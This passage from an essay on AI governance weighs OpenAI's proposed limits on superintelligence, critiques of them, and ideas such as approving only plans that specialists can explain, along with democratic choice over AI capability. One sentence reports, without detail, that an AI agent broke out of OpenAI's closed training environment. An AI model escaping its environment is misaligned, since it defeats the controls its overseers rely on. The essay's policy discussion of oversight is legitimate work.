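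OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to what matters for a ruling. But Constantin notes that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair, because the limit has no number and may loosen later. The demand for safeguards could still restrain a company if somebody independent decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

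OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. According to Constantin, an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's closed training environment in September. The company says it then paused training and testing of its strongest models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its competitors have the same reason to want a shared rule and to doubt that others will follow it.

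Even a limit that everyone obeyed might not keep plans understandable. Like the Riemann proof, a plan could be too long to read even if its ideas were familiar. A planner no cleverer than a good civil servant could still write 100 million words in a day. A country could instead limit the plans it accepts, for example by approving only those that independent specialists could explain and defend in public after a year of study. One country could adopt this rule alone, and nobody would have to measure intelligence. But that country would have to turn down the century plan, and a neighbour might accept a similar one and grow richer.

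How far AI should exceed human intelligence is itself a value question. Citizens could weigh slower medical progress against being able to follow what their government is doing, even if nobody could tell them exactly which cures they were giving up. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI, but said they didn't yet know how to design a process for this. Three years later, Constantin reports, the company again says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. People could make that decision before anyone has built a superintelligent planner, instead of waiting to vote on its finished plan.
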